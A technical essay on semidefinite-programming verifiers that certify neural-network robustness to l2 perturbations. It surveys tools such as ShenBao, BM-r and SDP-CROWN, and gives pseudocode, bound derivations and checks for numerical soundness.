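SDP methods for global analysis of deep networks handled l2 before l-infinity. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues used an SDP to bound the Lipschitz constant for l2 perturbations only. According to Wang and colleagues, another team claimed that the method could not be adapted to l-infinity, but later work adapted it. The one earlier l-infinity method, from 2018, used an SDP to bound the size of the network's gradient and worked only for networks with a single hidden layer. Raghunathan and colleagues used it as a baseline in their l-infinity tests.

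So the shortage that Wang and colleagues described is a narrow one. It concerns SDP verifiers, l2 perturbations and local analysis, all three together.

### SDPs for l2 balls before March 2023

The research literature has counterexamples to the claim even within that narrow scope. Zhang solved SDPs with l2 distances in 2020. MOSEK took 5 to 20 minutes per instance on his network with three hidden layers. For the convolutional network, he wrote his own solver, which limits the lifted matrix to rank two and took 15 to 60 minutes per instance.

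Those times are for his restricted problem, which uses a chosen target for the last layer's activations. When he turned to misclassification itself, the rank-two solver usually failed. It can prove its answer optimal only if the solution has rank one, which cannot happen when the relaxation is loose. He therefore went back to MOSEK and a network with a single hidden layer. He reported how often the relaxation was exact but did not report verified accuracy. Wang and colleagues cited the paper for its analysis of exactness but understandably did not count its code as a tool.

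The low-rank certifier is a stronger counterexample. The first version of *Overcoming the Convex Relaxation Barrier for Neural Network Verification* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) is dated 1 December 2022, three months before the claim. It already included the relaxation for an l2 ball and certified balls around MNIST images, with further tests on l-infinity boxes. This is the local l2 analysis with a semidefinite relaxation that Wang and colleagues said was missing. A later version, from 2023, links to a public MATLAB implementation called BM-r, but the code may not have been available when they made the claim in March.

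Another candidate is a public SDP verifier that nobody had presented as an l2 tool. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues released the code, which runs on GPUs, with *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020). They assumed l-infinity constraints "for ease of presentation" but stated that the method applies to any quadratic constraint on the input. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham also co-wrote the paper that claims there were no tools.

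Their method shows how small the mathematical change would be. It adds to the rival's lead one term per constraint, each a non-negative multiplier times the amount by which the constraint is satisfied. Maximising the sum over the network's variables gives a valid upper bound on the rival's lead for any choice of multipliers, and the solver searches for multipliers that make this bound small. For a ball, one would add the term

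μ(ρ² − ‖x − x̂‖²), with μ ≥ 0

The method also needs lower and upper limits on every input coordinate, which the smallest box around the ball can supply. The ball term then excludes the corners of that box. The published robustness experiments use l-infinity, so someone would still have to write and test the l2 version.

Fazlyab and colleagues had also proposed an SDP for checking networks. Zhang described it as a different relaxation that uses techniques from robust control. It too works with quadratic constraints, so an l2 ball is a natural input set.

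The claim that no tools existed is wrong about research, but it may well have been right about software that a newcomer could download in March 2023 and run on an l2 ball without modification. That depends on when BM-r became public and on how much adaptation a general solver can need and still count as a tool.

### An inventory

The following six programs show how SDP verifiers for local analysis have developed. The list is incomplete, as Chiu and colleagues also cite 2021 SDP methods by Batten, by Anderson, and by Newton and Papachristodoulou.

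| Program | First paper | Norm in main tests | Solver | Largest network in main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 2018 | l-infinity | MOSEK, through YALMIP | One hidden layer of 500 neurons |
| Zhang | 2020 | l2 | MOSEK and a rank-two solver | Two convolutional layers and one of 100 neurons, for the restricted problem |
| Dathathri and colleagues | 2020 | l-infinity | First-order method on GPUs | Convolutional network for CIFAR-10 |
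| BM-r, by Chiu and Zhang | 2022 | l2 | Knitro | Two hidden layers of 100 neurons |
| ShenBao, by Wang and colleagues | 2023 | l2 | MOSEK, through CVX | Two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons |
| SDP-CROWN, by Chiu and colleagues | 2025 | l2 | Bound propagation with an SDP-derived bound | About 65,000 neurons |

SDP-CROWN is a hybrid tool that uses semidefinite programming to derive a formula and then evaluates it inside a fast verifier, so it never solves a large semidefinite program.

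At least three of the six have public code. Raghunathan and colleagues put their code, data and experiments on CodaLab, Dathathri and colleagues published theirs in the jax_verify repository on GitHub, and BM-r is also on GitHub. But BM-r needs MATLAB and the Knitro solver, which are both commercial, and the 2018 program needs MATLAB and MOSEK.

Four of the six programs address l2, so by 2025 the imbalance was smaller than Wang and colleagues' remark suggests. But very few people wrote them. Richard Zhang wrote or co-wrote three of the four l2 programs, and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang co-wrote both l-infinity programs. With so few people in the field, whether a type of tool exists can depend on which problem one group chooses.

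### Can an l-infinity verifier stand in for an l2 verifier?

Any l-infinity verifier can produce an l2 certificate, but the certified radius is small. A box of half-width ε contains the l2 ball of radius ε, so a proof for the box also covers the ball. The SDP papers usually test MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, which gives an l2 radius of 0.1, whereas Chiu and Zhang certified most of their images at radius 1.

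Enlarging the box to cover the whole ball does not help. For a ball of radius 1, the box needs a half-width of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that box contains every possible image, including clear pictures of all the other digits. No useful classifier gives the same answer on all of them, so even an exact verifier cannot certify the box.

### What fast verifiers do with a ball

α,β-CROWN and related bound propagation tools do accept l2 balls. They first construct a linear function g·x + h that stays below the true class's lead throughout the box around the ball. They then minimise this function over the ball itself, which has the exact answer

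g·x̂ + h − ρ‖g‖

The second step is as precise as possible. The first step loses precision because g and h must be valid even at the corners of the box, far outside the ball.

How much this matters depends on the radius. Chiu and Zhang ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 MNIST images with an ordinarily trained network. At radius 0.3, PGD failed to fool the network on 916 images, and α,β-CROWN certified 797 of them. At radius 0.7, PGD failed on 485 images, and α,β-CROWN certified 124 of them, taking an average of 253 seconds per image. Chiu and Zhang's own verifier certified 381 at that radius, in an average of 156 seconds. The 2018 versions, CROWN and Fast-Lip, took about 15 milliseconds per image but certified none.

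Chiu and colleagues tested a larger network, with about 65,000 neurons, on CIFAR-10. α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images. β-CROWN, which splits uncertain ReLUs into separate cases, certified 5%, and BICCOS, which adds cutting planes, certified 6%. These runs took up to 289 seconds per image. Multiplying each layer's Lipschitz constant together takes almost no time and certified 47.5%.

A list of supported norms can therefore mislead someone choosing a tool. The bound propagation verifiers do support l2, and they may be enough for small radii. But at the radii where the SDP verifiers were most useful, bound propagation supports l2 largely in name only.

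### The mathematics was not the obstacle

SDP relaxations suit l2 balls no worse than l-infinity boxes, so the shortage of l2 tools must have another explanation. Raghunathan and colleagues stated in 2018 that their method could certify robustness to l2 attacks, and Dathathri and colleagues made the same point about all quadratic constraints in 2020. Chiu and Zhang treated the l2 ball as their main case and moved their l-infinity experiments to an appendix.

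Some researchers may still have believed that the methods were tied to one norm. Wang and colleagues describe the earlier SDP papers as designed for specific tasks and hard for other researchers to approach, partly because some of the papers claimed that a technique could not transfer to another setting. They count the 2018 SDP paper among these, which is odd, because that paper explicitly says its technique would transfer to l2. Their clearest example, the claim about Lipschitz constants, concerned a move from l2 to l-infinity. Their account is good evidence of how the field looked to newcomers, but it is weaker as an explanation for the missing l2 tools, since anyone who read the 2018 paper to the end would have seen its statement about l2.

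### The first papers chose the box, and later ones kept it

Raghunathan and colleagues said they chose l-infinity because it was the common attack model and because securing deep ReLU networks remained an unsolved problem even there. The choice also let them test their method on a network from their own earlier work and on one that Wong and Kolter had trained to minimise an LP bound, and compare it with the existing certificates at ε = 0.1.

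Two years later, Dathathri and colleagues again used MNIST at ε = 0.1 and reported 88% verified accuracy on a convolutional network, up from 1% with an LP relaxation. Readers can compare that figure with other l-infinity results for similar networks, but fewer published results would have been available for comparison in l2. Maleki and colleagues still used l-infinity benchmarks for their cone-programming verifier in 2026.

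Even the l2 work reused networks from l-infinity research. Chiu and Zhang got their l2 results on three MNIST networks from Salman and colleagues, who had measured in 2019 how far LP relaxations fall short. Two of the networks had been trained for robustness at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, but none had been trained for robustness to l2 perturbations.

The papers document the initial choice of l-infinity and the repeated use of the same benchmarks. This strongly suggests, but does not prove, that researchers stayed with l-infinity to keep their results comparable. That motive would explain why the papers that followed most directly from the first did not test a change that the first paper called possible.

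### Competition formats

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, encourages developers to support whatever its benchmarks contain. Its queries use the VNN-LIB format, which originally described the allowed inputs and outputs with linear inequalities. Two inequalities per pixel describe a box exactly, but no finite number can describe an l2 ball exactly, and a polytope that encloses the ball with few faces has corners far outside it.

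A workaround is to add a network output that computes the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², and then check whether any input in the surrounding box has a squared distance of at most ρ² and a rival score at least as high as the true one. Both conditions are linear in the outputs, so the format can express them. However, the verifier must support squaring as a network operation and track how the distance and the scores depend on the same input. A tool that bounds the distance and the scores separately would lose most of the benefit of restricting inputs to the ball.

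The competition cannot have caused the original preference for boxes, because it began in 2020, two years after the first multi-layer SDP paper. It also didn't stop developers from supporting l2, since α,β-CROWN won in 2021 and 2022 and Chiu and Zhang could still run it on balls. Its influence on SDP tools is probably indirect. Chiu and colleagues point out that many of the highly ranked entrants rely on bound propagation because it scales to large networks. A timeout earns no points, so a general SDP solver that needs many minutes per image would do badly on any norm. The competition therefore gives developers little reason to build SDP verifiers and, as long as its queries are linear, little reason to improve their handling of balls. This is an inference, because no SDP author cited here gives either reason.

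### Components that assume a box

Several parts of a verifier besides its central optimisation problem assume that the input region is a box. The pre-activation bounds are the most important of these, and Raghunathan and colleagues compute theirs from the box by interval arithmetic. Someone who changed only the input constraint of their SDP to an l2 ball could compute the bounds from the box around the ball, and the proofs would remain valid. But for a first-layer neuron whose 784 weights all have the same magnitude, the resulting range would be 28 times wider than the true range over the ball. The deeper layers of the SDP depend on these bounds, so much of its advantage could disappear.

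Chiu and Zhang wanted to compare their method with the best possible LP verifier, which solves a linear program for every hidden neuron to obtain the tightest pre-activation bounds. Salman and colleagues had published an implementation, but only for l-infinity, so Chiu and Zhang rewrote the algorithm for l2 and then checked their version against the original on l-infinity problems.

Bound propagation also has stronger theoretical support when the input set is a box. Chiu and colleagues cite a result by Salman and colleagues that its linear bounds are essentially optimal for each neuron in that case. This optimality does not extend to a ball.

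Adding l2 support to a tool built around boxes takes more than a one-line change, for well-documented reasons, but the work is modest. The first-layer range over a ball has a simple formula, and a small team rewrote the LP verifier as a side task. Dependence on boxes would therefore have delayed someone who wanted an l2 tool, but not stopped them.

### Cheaper ways to certify a ball

A developer who needs l2 guarantees has alternatives to an SDP. They can build a network whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, penalise the constant during training, or use randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier by adding noise to its inputs. These methods work best when the developer can choose or retrain the model. For example, on networks trained to suit its bound, BCP certified about as many images as ShenBao in Wang and colleagues' tests. BCP needed about two seconds for all 200 images, whereas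 ShenBao took over 100 seconds for one of the nine SDPs that each image requires.

This probably reduced the demand for l2 SDPs, but the evidence is circumstantial. Methods that take little compute exist for l-infinity too, including training against LP bounds, yet researchers still developed SDPs for boxes. An SDP can also certify images that these methods cannot. On the PGD-trained network with two hidden layers, ShenBao certified many images at every radius tested, while BCP certified none. A method that depends on special training is of little use to someone who cannot retrain the network.

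### The cost of solving any large SDP

Long running times and high memory use held back SDP verifiers for every norm. Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the LP. With a general interior-point solver, the time per iteration can grow with the sixth power of the number of neurons and the memory with the fourth, so doubling the number of neurons can multiply the time per iteration by 64 and the memory by 16. Chiu and Zhang put the practical limit of such solvers at a few hundred to a thousand neurons. Specialised solvers can handle larger networks, but according to Chiu and colleagues they too are impractical above 10,000 neurons.

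Few SDP verifiers of any kind exist because the method takes so much computation that each group had to write a solver or accept very small networks. Computation alone does not explain the preference for l-infinity boxes over l2 balls, since replacing the box with a ball removes hundreds of constraints and leaves the matrix the same size. The earliest groups had already settled on l-infinity for their own reasons, and with so few projects, a modest preference was enough to leave almost no tools for l2.

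Zhang similarly noted in 2020 that, in other fields, efficient solvers for particular SDPs appeared only after researchers had sufficiently justified their use. He wrote his paper mainly to establish whether robustness certification justified the effort. Two of the three l2 programs that followed came from his group.

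## What does it take to build an l2 certifier?

A basic l2 certifier can be a short program, because existing software does the optimisation. Wang and colleagues wrote ShenBao in MATLAB with CVX, a package that lets users write convex problems in near-textbook notation and translates them for a solver, here MOSEK. Bounding the hidden neurons and testing the program are harder, since a mistake in the constraints can produce a false proof.

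### The steps in order

This pseudocode certifies one image for a network with one hidden layer. The symbol ∘ means multiplication entry by entry.

```
certify(W, b, U, d, x̂, t, ρ):     # hidden layer W, b; output layer U, d; true class t
    if the network does not assign x̂ to class t: return "misclassified"
    l, u = lower and upper bounds on W x + b over the ball
    lo = max(l, 0);  hi = max(u, 0)
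    for each rival class k:
        c = U[k] − U[t];  c₀ = d[k] − d[t]
        P = [1 xᵀ zᵀ; x X Y; z Yᵀ Z], positive semidefinite
        best = maximum of c·z + c₀ subject to
            z ≥ 0,  z ≥ W x + b                     # ReLU
            diag(Z) ≤ diag(W Y) + b∘z               # ReLU
            trace(X) − 2 x̂·x + ‖x̂‖² ≤ ρ²            # ball
            diag(X) ≤ x                             # valid pixels
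            diag(Z) ≤ (lo + hi)∘z − lo∘hi           # bounds on hidden neurons
        if the solver failed or best ≥ 0: return "unknown"
    return "certified"
```

The code first has to reproduce the network exactly, including any preprocessing of the image. Many networks subtract a mean μ from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation σ. The certifier can absorb this step by replacing the first layer's W with W/σ and subtracting Wμ/σ from its b, which keeps ρ in pixel units. If the code works with rescaled inputs instead, the radius must become ρ/σ. For MNIST, σ is about 0.31, so a certificate for an unconverted radius of 1 proves robustness only to a radius of 0.31 in pixel units.

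The objective for each rival class comes from the difference between two rows of the output layer. Nothing else differs between the nine programs for an MNIST image, so the code can build the constraints once and reuse them. It should also start with the highest-scoring rival, because one failure ends the attempt.

Wang and colleagues write the ReLU constraints with the inequality shown above, while Raghunathan and colleagues require diag(Z) to equal the right-hand side. Every real run of the network satisfies both versions, and the equality never gives a looser bound than the inequality.

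The valid-pixel constraint excludes inputs that are not images. Most of an MNIST image is black, and without this constraint the ball contains points where black pixels have negative values. Chiu and Zhang add the linear limits 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 to their l2 programs. The pseudocode has a stronger version, based on how Raghunathan and colleagues write input limits. A pixel lies between 0 and 1 exactly when x(x − 1) ≤ 0, which becomes Xⱼⱼ ≤ xⱼ in the lifted matrix. This prevents a pixel with the value 0 from having a positive "square" Xⱼⱼ, which the linear limits allow.

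The program in Wang and colleagues' paper has neither valid-pixel constraints nor bounds on hidden neurons. Its certificates are still valid and cover the whole l2 ball, including points that are not images. Adding the constraints can only lower the program's maximum, so the certifier may succeed on more images.

At the end, the code compares each maximum with zero and certifies the image if the value for every rival is clearly negative. A value such as −0.0000001 needs more care, because the solver works to finite precision.

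### How large the program is

ShenBao's smaller network has 784 inputs and 64 hidden neurons. Its lifted matrix has a row for each of these and one for the constant 1, so its order is 849. The matrix is symmetric, so it has 849 × 850 / 2 = 360,825 free entries. The printed program has only 194 scalar constraints: three for each ReLU, one for the ball and one that sets the top left entry to 1.

The larger network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, which gives a 977 × 977 matrix with about 478,000 free entries. This is close to the practical limit of a general solver, which Chiu and Zhang illustrate with a matrix of about 985 rows.

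The 849 × 849 matrix is easy to store, since it takes up less than 6 megabytes in double precision. An interior-point solver spends its time solving large systems of linear equations at every iteration. The time this takes depends on the number of constraints as well as the size of the matrix. Between ShenBao's two networks, the order of the matrix grows by only 15%, but the number of constraints triples to 578 and the average solving time quadruples. The extra constraints may therefore explain much of the increase in solving time.

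In both networks, most of the matrix's rows represent pixels. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values, so its matrix would have 4.7 million free entries for the input alone.

### Bounds that hold over the ball

For a first-layer neuron with weights w, the exact range over the ball is w·x̂ + b ± ρ‖w‖. For the second layer, the code can use either of two simple rules.

One is interval arithmetic, starting from the first layer's ranges. The other uses the first layer's spectral norm ‖W₁‖, its largest stretching factor. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the value entering second-layer neuron i differs from its value at x̂ by at most

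‖wᵢ‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ρ

where wᵢ is that neuron's row of weights. Deeper layers add one spectral norm each.

In a small example network from Chiu and colleagues, one second-layer neuron receives ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), and the network's input lies in the l2 ball of radius 1 around (1, 1). Each ReLU ranges from 0 to 2, so interval arithmetic puts the neuron's input between −2 and 2. The norm rule gives ±√2 · 1 · 1, or about ±1.41, which is the exact range. Interval arithmetic does better in other cases, such as when every first-layer ReLU stays off throughout the ball. The neuron's input is then constant, and interval arithmetic gives its exact value, while the norm rule still gives a wider range. Both methods give valid ranges, so the code can compute both and keep the overlap.

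The centre of the range must be the value the network computes at x̂. Chiu and colleagues print a formula for this centre that multiplies the weight matrices without the ReLUs between them. This is probably a slip of notation, but code that followed it literally could produce false proofs. Suppose a network has two layers of one neuron each, with weights −1 and 1, and x ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The first ReLU is always off, so the second neuron always receives 0, but the printed formula puts its input between −1.5 and −0.5.

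Chiu and Zhang measured how much these bounds help by running their verifier with and without them on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They obtained the bounds by solving linear programs for every hidden neuron. Their solver limits the rank of the matrix, but the bound it reports comes from the dual of the convex SDP, so an exact solver for the same SDP would certify at least as many images. The counts are out of 1,000.

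| Training | Radius ρ | Survive PGD | Certified without bounds | Certified with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 866 | 911 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 732 | 534 | 696 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 187 | 381 |
| On PGD examples | 1.0 | 774 | 757 | 762 |
| On PGD examples | 1.3 | 614 | 559 | 569 |
| On PGD examples | 1.5 | 471 | 392 | 411 |

On the ordinary network at radius 0.7, the bounds double the number of certified images but raise the average time per image from 30 to 156 seconds. On the PGD-trained network, they add at most 19 certified images.

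A certifier for networks with only one hidden layer might omit the bounds on hidden neurons, but they are essential for deep networks. Chiu and Zhang compared average lower bounds on the robustness margin for PGD-trained networks with four, six and nine hidden layers. Without bounds on hidden neurons, the SDP became loose at six layers, and at nine it was looser than the best linear program. With them, it stayed clearly tighter than the linear program at all three depths.

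### Biases, convolutions and other activations

Papers often leave out the biases to keep the formulas short. Chiu and colleagues do so throughout, and Raghunathan and colleagues do so in their derivation but not in their experiments. A programmer who copies such a formula has to restore the biases in both the linear constraint, z ≥ Wx + b, and the quadratic one, where they add the term b∘z. Omitting that term can make the certifier unsound. For example, a neuron with a bias of 1 and an input of 0 outputs 1, so Z, which represents the output's square, should also be 1. Without the bias term, the constraint would require Z ≤ 0. The program would then exclude a real run of the network, so its bound would no longer certify the network.

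A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of its input and reuses the same weights for every patch. It is still a linear map, so the code can represent it as an ordinary weight matrix with many zeros. For example, the first layer of one MNIST network that Chiu and colleagues tested has 16 filters of 4 by 4 pixels and produces 3,136 outputs. Its matrix has about 2.5 million entries, and only about 2% of them can be nonzero.

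The mathematics therefore stays the same, but the program becomes much larger. That network has two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, and its lifted matrix would have 5,589 rows and 15.6 million free entries, 43 times as many as ShenBao's smaller program has. Chiu and colleagues also tried the low-rank SDP verifier on nine networks, one fully connected and eight convolutional. It took 0.3 hours per image on the fully connected network and was too slow to evaluate on any of the convolutional ones.

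Average pooling is linear too. Max pooling needs extra ReLUs, since max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p).

Some other activations fit easily. A leaky ReLU returns y when y is positive and ay when it is negative, for some a between 0 and 1. Three inequalities describe it exactly: z ≥ y, z ≥ ay and (z − y)(z − ay) ≤ 0. Wang and colleagues treat a ReLU that stops rising at a ceiling θ, and write it as

ReLU(θ − ReLU(θ − y))

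This takes six inequalities and one extra variable per neuron, and each extra variable adds a row to the matrix. No finite set of quadratic inequalities can describe a smooth activation such as tanh exactly, because it involves exponentials. Wang and colleagues suggest enclosing it between two piecewise linear functions built from ReLUs. Adding pieces can make the enclosure as tight as desired, but each one enlarges the matrix.

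A different output rule may require only a new objective. Some face-recognition networks scale their last hidden vector z to length 1 and choose the nearest of several reference vectors. If o is the correct reference and õ is another, the network prefers o to õ when (o − õ)·z is positive. Scaling z to length 1 does not change that sign, so the certifier can ignore the scaling and minimise (o − õ)·z under the same constraints.

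### Testing for false proofs

A certifier is wrong if it certifies a vulnerable image, whereas failing to certify robust images only makes it less useful. The most direct check is to attack every certified image with PGD at the same radius. If PGD changes the network's answer for any of them, there is an error somewhere. Wang and colleagues used PGD for a similar sanity check, and ShenBao never certified more images than survived the attack. Comparing images one by one is stricter than comparing totals, because the totals can look consistent even when PGD succeeds on a certified image.

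The attack and the certifier must use the same set of inputs. If the certifier assumes pixel values stay in the valid range and PGD does not clip its images to that range, PGD can "break" a certified image by using negative pixel values, even though the code is correct.

Chiu and Zhang certified an image of the digit 1 at radius 1.7, and PGD found an attack on it at radius 2.0, where the altered image had begun to look like a 7. These results are consistent, and they mean the smallest successful perturbation is between 1.7 and 2.0 in length. If PGD had succeeded at 1.5, the certificate would have been false.

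PGD can miss errors, since a false certificate goes unnoticed whenever the attack is too weak to find the adversarial example. Other tests examine the constraints themselves:

- Choose random valid images in the ball, run each through the network, form v = (1, x, z) and P = vvᵀ, and check that P satisfies every constraint. A missing bias term or a false neuron bound will usually show up here, without any call to the solver.
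- Solve examples with known answers. With pixel limits and neuron bounds switched off, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on the ball of radius 1 around the origin should give 1.414, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) should give 2.
- Shrink the radius towards zero. The bound should approach the rival's actual lead at x̂, and it should never rise as the radius shrinks.
- Replace the ball with a box and compare the results with those of a published l-infinity verifier.

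Running PGD before the SDP also saves time, because an image that PGD has already broken cannot have a valid certificate.

### The ShenBao experiment

Wang and colleagues compared ShenBao with BCP on 200 MNIST images held out of training. They trained the small, 64-neuron network in three ways: normally, on PGD examples, and with BCP's bound as part of the training objective. For the medium network, the larger of the two, they report results only for PGD and BCP training. They tested each network trained for robustness at one radius below its training radius, one equal to it and one above it.

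| Network and training | Correct without attack | Radius ρ | Survive PGD | ShenBao | BCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 200 | 0.3 | 181 | 126 | 58 |
| | | 0.5 | 138 | 70 | 5 |
| | | 0.7 | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Small, BCP at 0.5 | 198 | 0.3 | 192 | 186 | 188 |
| | | 0.5 | 190 | 177 | 176 |
| | | 0.7 | 182 | 156 | 158 |
| Small, PGD at 0.5 | 198 | 0.3 | 196 | 193 | 159 |
| | | 0.5 | 191 | 178 | 72 |
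| | | 0.7 | 182 | 161 | 12 |
| Medium, BCP at 1.0 | 193 | 0.7 | 182 | 151 | 158 |
| | | 1.0 | 166 | 126 | 128 |
| | | 1.3 | 146 | 100 | 105 |
| Medium, PGD at 1.0 | 199 | 0.7 | 195 | 177 | 0 |
| | | 1.0 | 179 | 142 | 0 |
| | | 1.3 | 167 | 90 | 0 |

The most striking result is for the medium network with PGD training, where ShenBao certified 177 images at radius 0.7 and BCP certified none. The 177 certificates also show that PGD training can produce provable robustness even though it isn't designed to make robustness provable.

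They also affect the choice of training method. At radius 0.7, ShenBao certified more images on the PGD-trained medium network than the 158 that the better of the two tools certified on the BCP-trained one. The PGD-trained network also led at radius 1.0, by 142 to 128, but trailed at 1.3, by 90 to 105. It classified six more unattacked images correctly. Wang and colleagues report one network per setting, and a second training run might have changed these counts.

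On the BCP-trained networks, BCP certified two to seven more images than ShenBao in five of the six settings. With only 200 images, these small differences are weak evidence about which tool is better there, but they show that the SDP is not always tighter. BCP uses bounds on the hidden neurons, which the printed SDP lacks, so adding them to ShenBao might have removed the deficit.

Wang and colleagues describe their framework, ShenBao, as 60% better than BCP on average. The counts in their table add up to 2,053 certificates for ShenBao and 1,219 for BCP, so ShenBao's total is 68% higher. They cannot have averaged the percentage gains of all 15 settings, because BCP certified nothing in four of them and the gain is undefined there. BCP's total is 59% of ShenBao's, so they may have mistaken that ratio for the improvement.

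Both averages depend heavily on which networks were included. BCP leads by 913 certificates to 896 on the two BCP-trained networks, but ShenBao leads by 1,157 to 306 on the other three. A larger share of BCP-trained networks would have made the average gain smaller.

The choice of baseline matters as much. On a PGD-trained network from Salman and colleagues, at radius 1.0, Chiu and Zhang certified 757 of 1,000 images with an SDP relaxation that, like ShenBao's printed program, had no bounds on hidden neurons. Fast-Lip certified 30 images, CROWN 45, the best linear program 209 and α,β-CROWN 672. The SDP method thus certified 25 times as many images as Fast-Lip, but only 13% more than α,β-CROWN. BCP's zeros therefore show that BCP fails on the network it was tested on, but not that other fast verifiers would fail there too. ShenBao's experiment is good evidence that a general SDP solver can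 certify small networks well, but weak evidence of how much better SDPs are than the alternatives.

### Running time

MOSEK took an average of 102.4 seconds to solve each program from the small network and 426.2 seconds for each from the medium one. Solving all nine programs in sequence would take about 15 minutes per image on the small network and 64 minutes on the medium one. BCP took 2.1 seconds for all 200 images on the small network and 1.8 seconds on the medium one. Part of the gap comes from the hardware, because BCP ran on GPUs and MOSEK could use only CPUs.

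At these rates, solving every program for all 200 images would take about 51 hours for each radius on the small network and almost nine days on the medium one. Running the 15 settings in the table one after another would take about 72 days. The programs are independent, and Wang and colleagues had a workstation with 48 processors, so they could run many at once. Even so, a test on 10,000 images would need 50 times as much computing, which may help explain why they used a sample of 200.

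## When does a solver's output count as a proof?

A solver's reported optimum is not yet a proof, because the solver works with rounded numbers and stops once its answer meets a tolerance. Suppose the true minimum of an SDP for the robustness margin is −0.02. If the solver stops early at a matrix that satisfies every constraint, it reports a value above the minimum, perhaps 0.01. A certifier that treats this value as the true minimum then declares the image robust without proof.

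A solver can return a matrix that slightly violates the constraints, and the value it reports may then be above or below the true minimum. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which MOSEK's solution missed the equality constraints by about 0.00001. A tolerance setting in MOSEK can also let through matrices with slightly negative eigenvalues.

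### Any valid multipliers give a bound

The dual problem avoids this difficulty, because even a poor solution of it gives a valid bound. Take any real run of the network and form v = (1, x, h), where h holds the hidden activations, and P = vvᵀ. The margin is a linear function of P, written ⟨F, P⟩. P also satisfies a list of inequalities gₖ(P) ≤ 0, such as the ball constraint, and a list of equalities hₖ(P) = 0. Multiply each inequality by a number yₖ ≥ 0 and each equality by any number zₖ, and add the results to the margin. The inequalities can only lower the total, and the equalities leave it unchanged:

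margin ≥ ⟨F, P⟩ + Σ yₖgₖ(P) + Σ zₖhₖ(P) = z₀ + ⟨S, P⟩

Here z₀ is the multiplier for the condition that the top left entry of P equals 1, and the dual slack matrix S contains all the coefficients of P. Since P = vvᵀ, the last term equals vᵀSv. If S is positive semidefinite, this term cannot be negative, so the margin is at least z₀ for every allowed input. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that maximize z₀ while keeping S positive semidefinite, but any multipliers that meet the conditions give a z₀ that is a proven lower bound on the margin.

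A network with one input x between −1 and 1 and one neuron h = ReLU(x) shows what such a proof looks like. Let the true class have a constant score of 1.2 and the rival the score h, so the smallest margin is 0.2. With the multiplier ½ for x² ≤ 1 and the multiplier 1 for h(h − x) ≤ 0, the argument becomes an identity:

1.2 − h = 0.2 + ½(x − h)² + ½(h − 1)² + ½(1 − x²) + h(x − h)

The two squares make up vᵀSv. The next term is non-negative because |x| ≤ 1, and the last is zero for a real ReLU. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out, without knowing how the solver found the multipliers.

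### Correcting for a slightly negative eigenvalue

In practice the solver's multipliers are also slightly wrong. A certifier can set any negative yₖ to zero, but S may still have a smallest eigenvalue λmin(S) just below zero. Chiu and Zhang correct for this with the inequality vᵀSv ≥ λmin(S)·‖v‖², which holds for every symmetric matrix. The squared length ‖v‖² is the trace of the lifted matrix, so if R² is an upper limit on that trace, then

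margin ≥ z₀ + R²·min(0, λmin(S))

Suppose the solver in the one-neuron example returns the right multipliers except for z₀, which it overstates as 0.21. The smallest eigenvalue of S is then −0.00337. Since 1 + x² + h² is at most 3, the corrected bound is 0.21 − 3 × 0.00337, or 0.1999, just below the true margin.

A larger network has a larger R², so the solver must be more accurate. If z₀ = 0.05 and R² = 500, an eigenvalue of −0.00001 lowers the bound to 0.045, which still certifies the image against that rival. An eigenvalue of −0.001 lowers it to −0.45, which does not. The bound reaches zero at an eigenvalue of −0.0001.

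One of Chiu and Zhang's later theorems is printed with max where this formula has min, so code that copies it would omit the correction exactly when it is needed.

Dathathri and colleagues used a similar repair in 2020. They rescale every variable to lie between −1 and 1, using the pre-activation bounds, so that no diagonal entry of the lifted matrix exceeds 1 and R² is the number of rows. They give the limit on each diagonal entry its own multiplier and raise all the multipliers by the size of the negative eigenvalue, which makes the slack matrix positive semidefinite again. The bound is valid after every iteration, so the solver can stop as soon as the bound certifies the image.

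### What the correction takes for granted

The corrected bound is a proof only if R² really limits the trace. Chiu and Zhang assume that R is large enough and do not derive a value for it, but a certifier can compute one. Every input in the ball has length at most r₀ = ‖x̂‖ + ρ, and the activations of each following layer have length at most

rₖ₊₁ = ‖W‖·rₖ + ‖b‖

where W and b are that layer's weights and biases. One plus the sum of the squares of these lengths is a safe R². Pre-activation bounds often give a smaller one, because no activation can exceed its upper bound.

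A proof also needs an eigenvalue that is guaranteed not to exceed the true smallest one. Common iterative routines approach the smallest eigenvalue from above, so stopping early makes the correction too small. Even a full eigenvalue computation has rounding error, which Chiu and Zhang do not address. For a matrix of about 1,000 rows in double precision, this error is typically near 10⁻¹³ times the size of the largest eigenvalue, so it matters only if the bound is tiny or the multipliers are very large. A strict certifier could pick a number t slightly below the computed eigenvalue, use interval arithmetic to prove that S − tI is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix, and then use t in the formula.

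Correcting the final result cannot repair a false constraint, such as a pre-activation bound that is too narrow. When linear programs compute the pre-activation bounds, as in Chiu and Zhang's work, each program needs its own valid dual bound.

### Deep networks and interior-point vanishing

An SDP is strictly feasible if its constraints are satisfied by at least one positive definite matrix, meaning one whose eigenvalues are all above zero. If the SDP and its dual are both strictly feasible, both have optimal solutions and their optimal values are equal. An interior-point solver can therefore detect the optimum by checking whether the gap between the primal and dual objective values has closed. Without strict feasibility, the gap may never close numerically, and the solver can fail or return wrong values.

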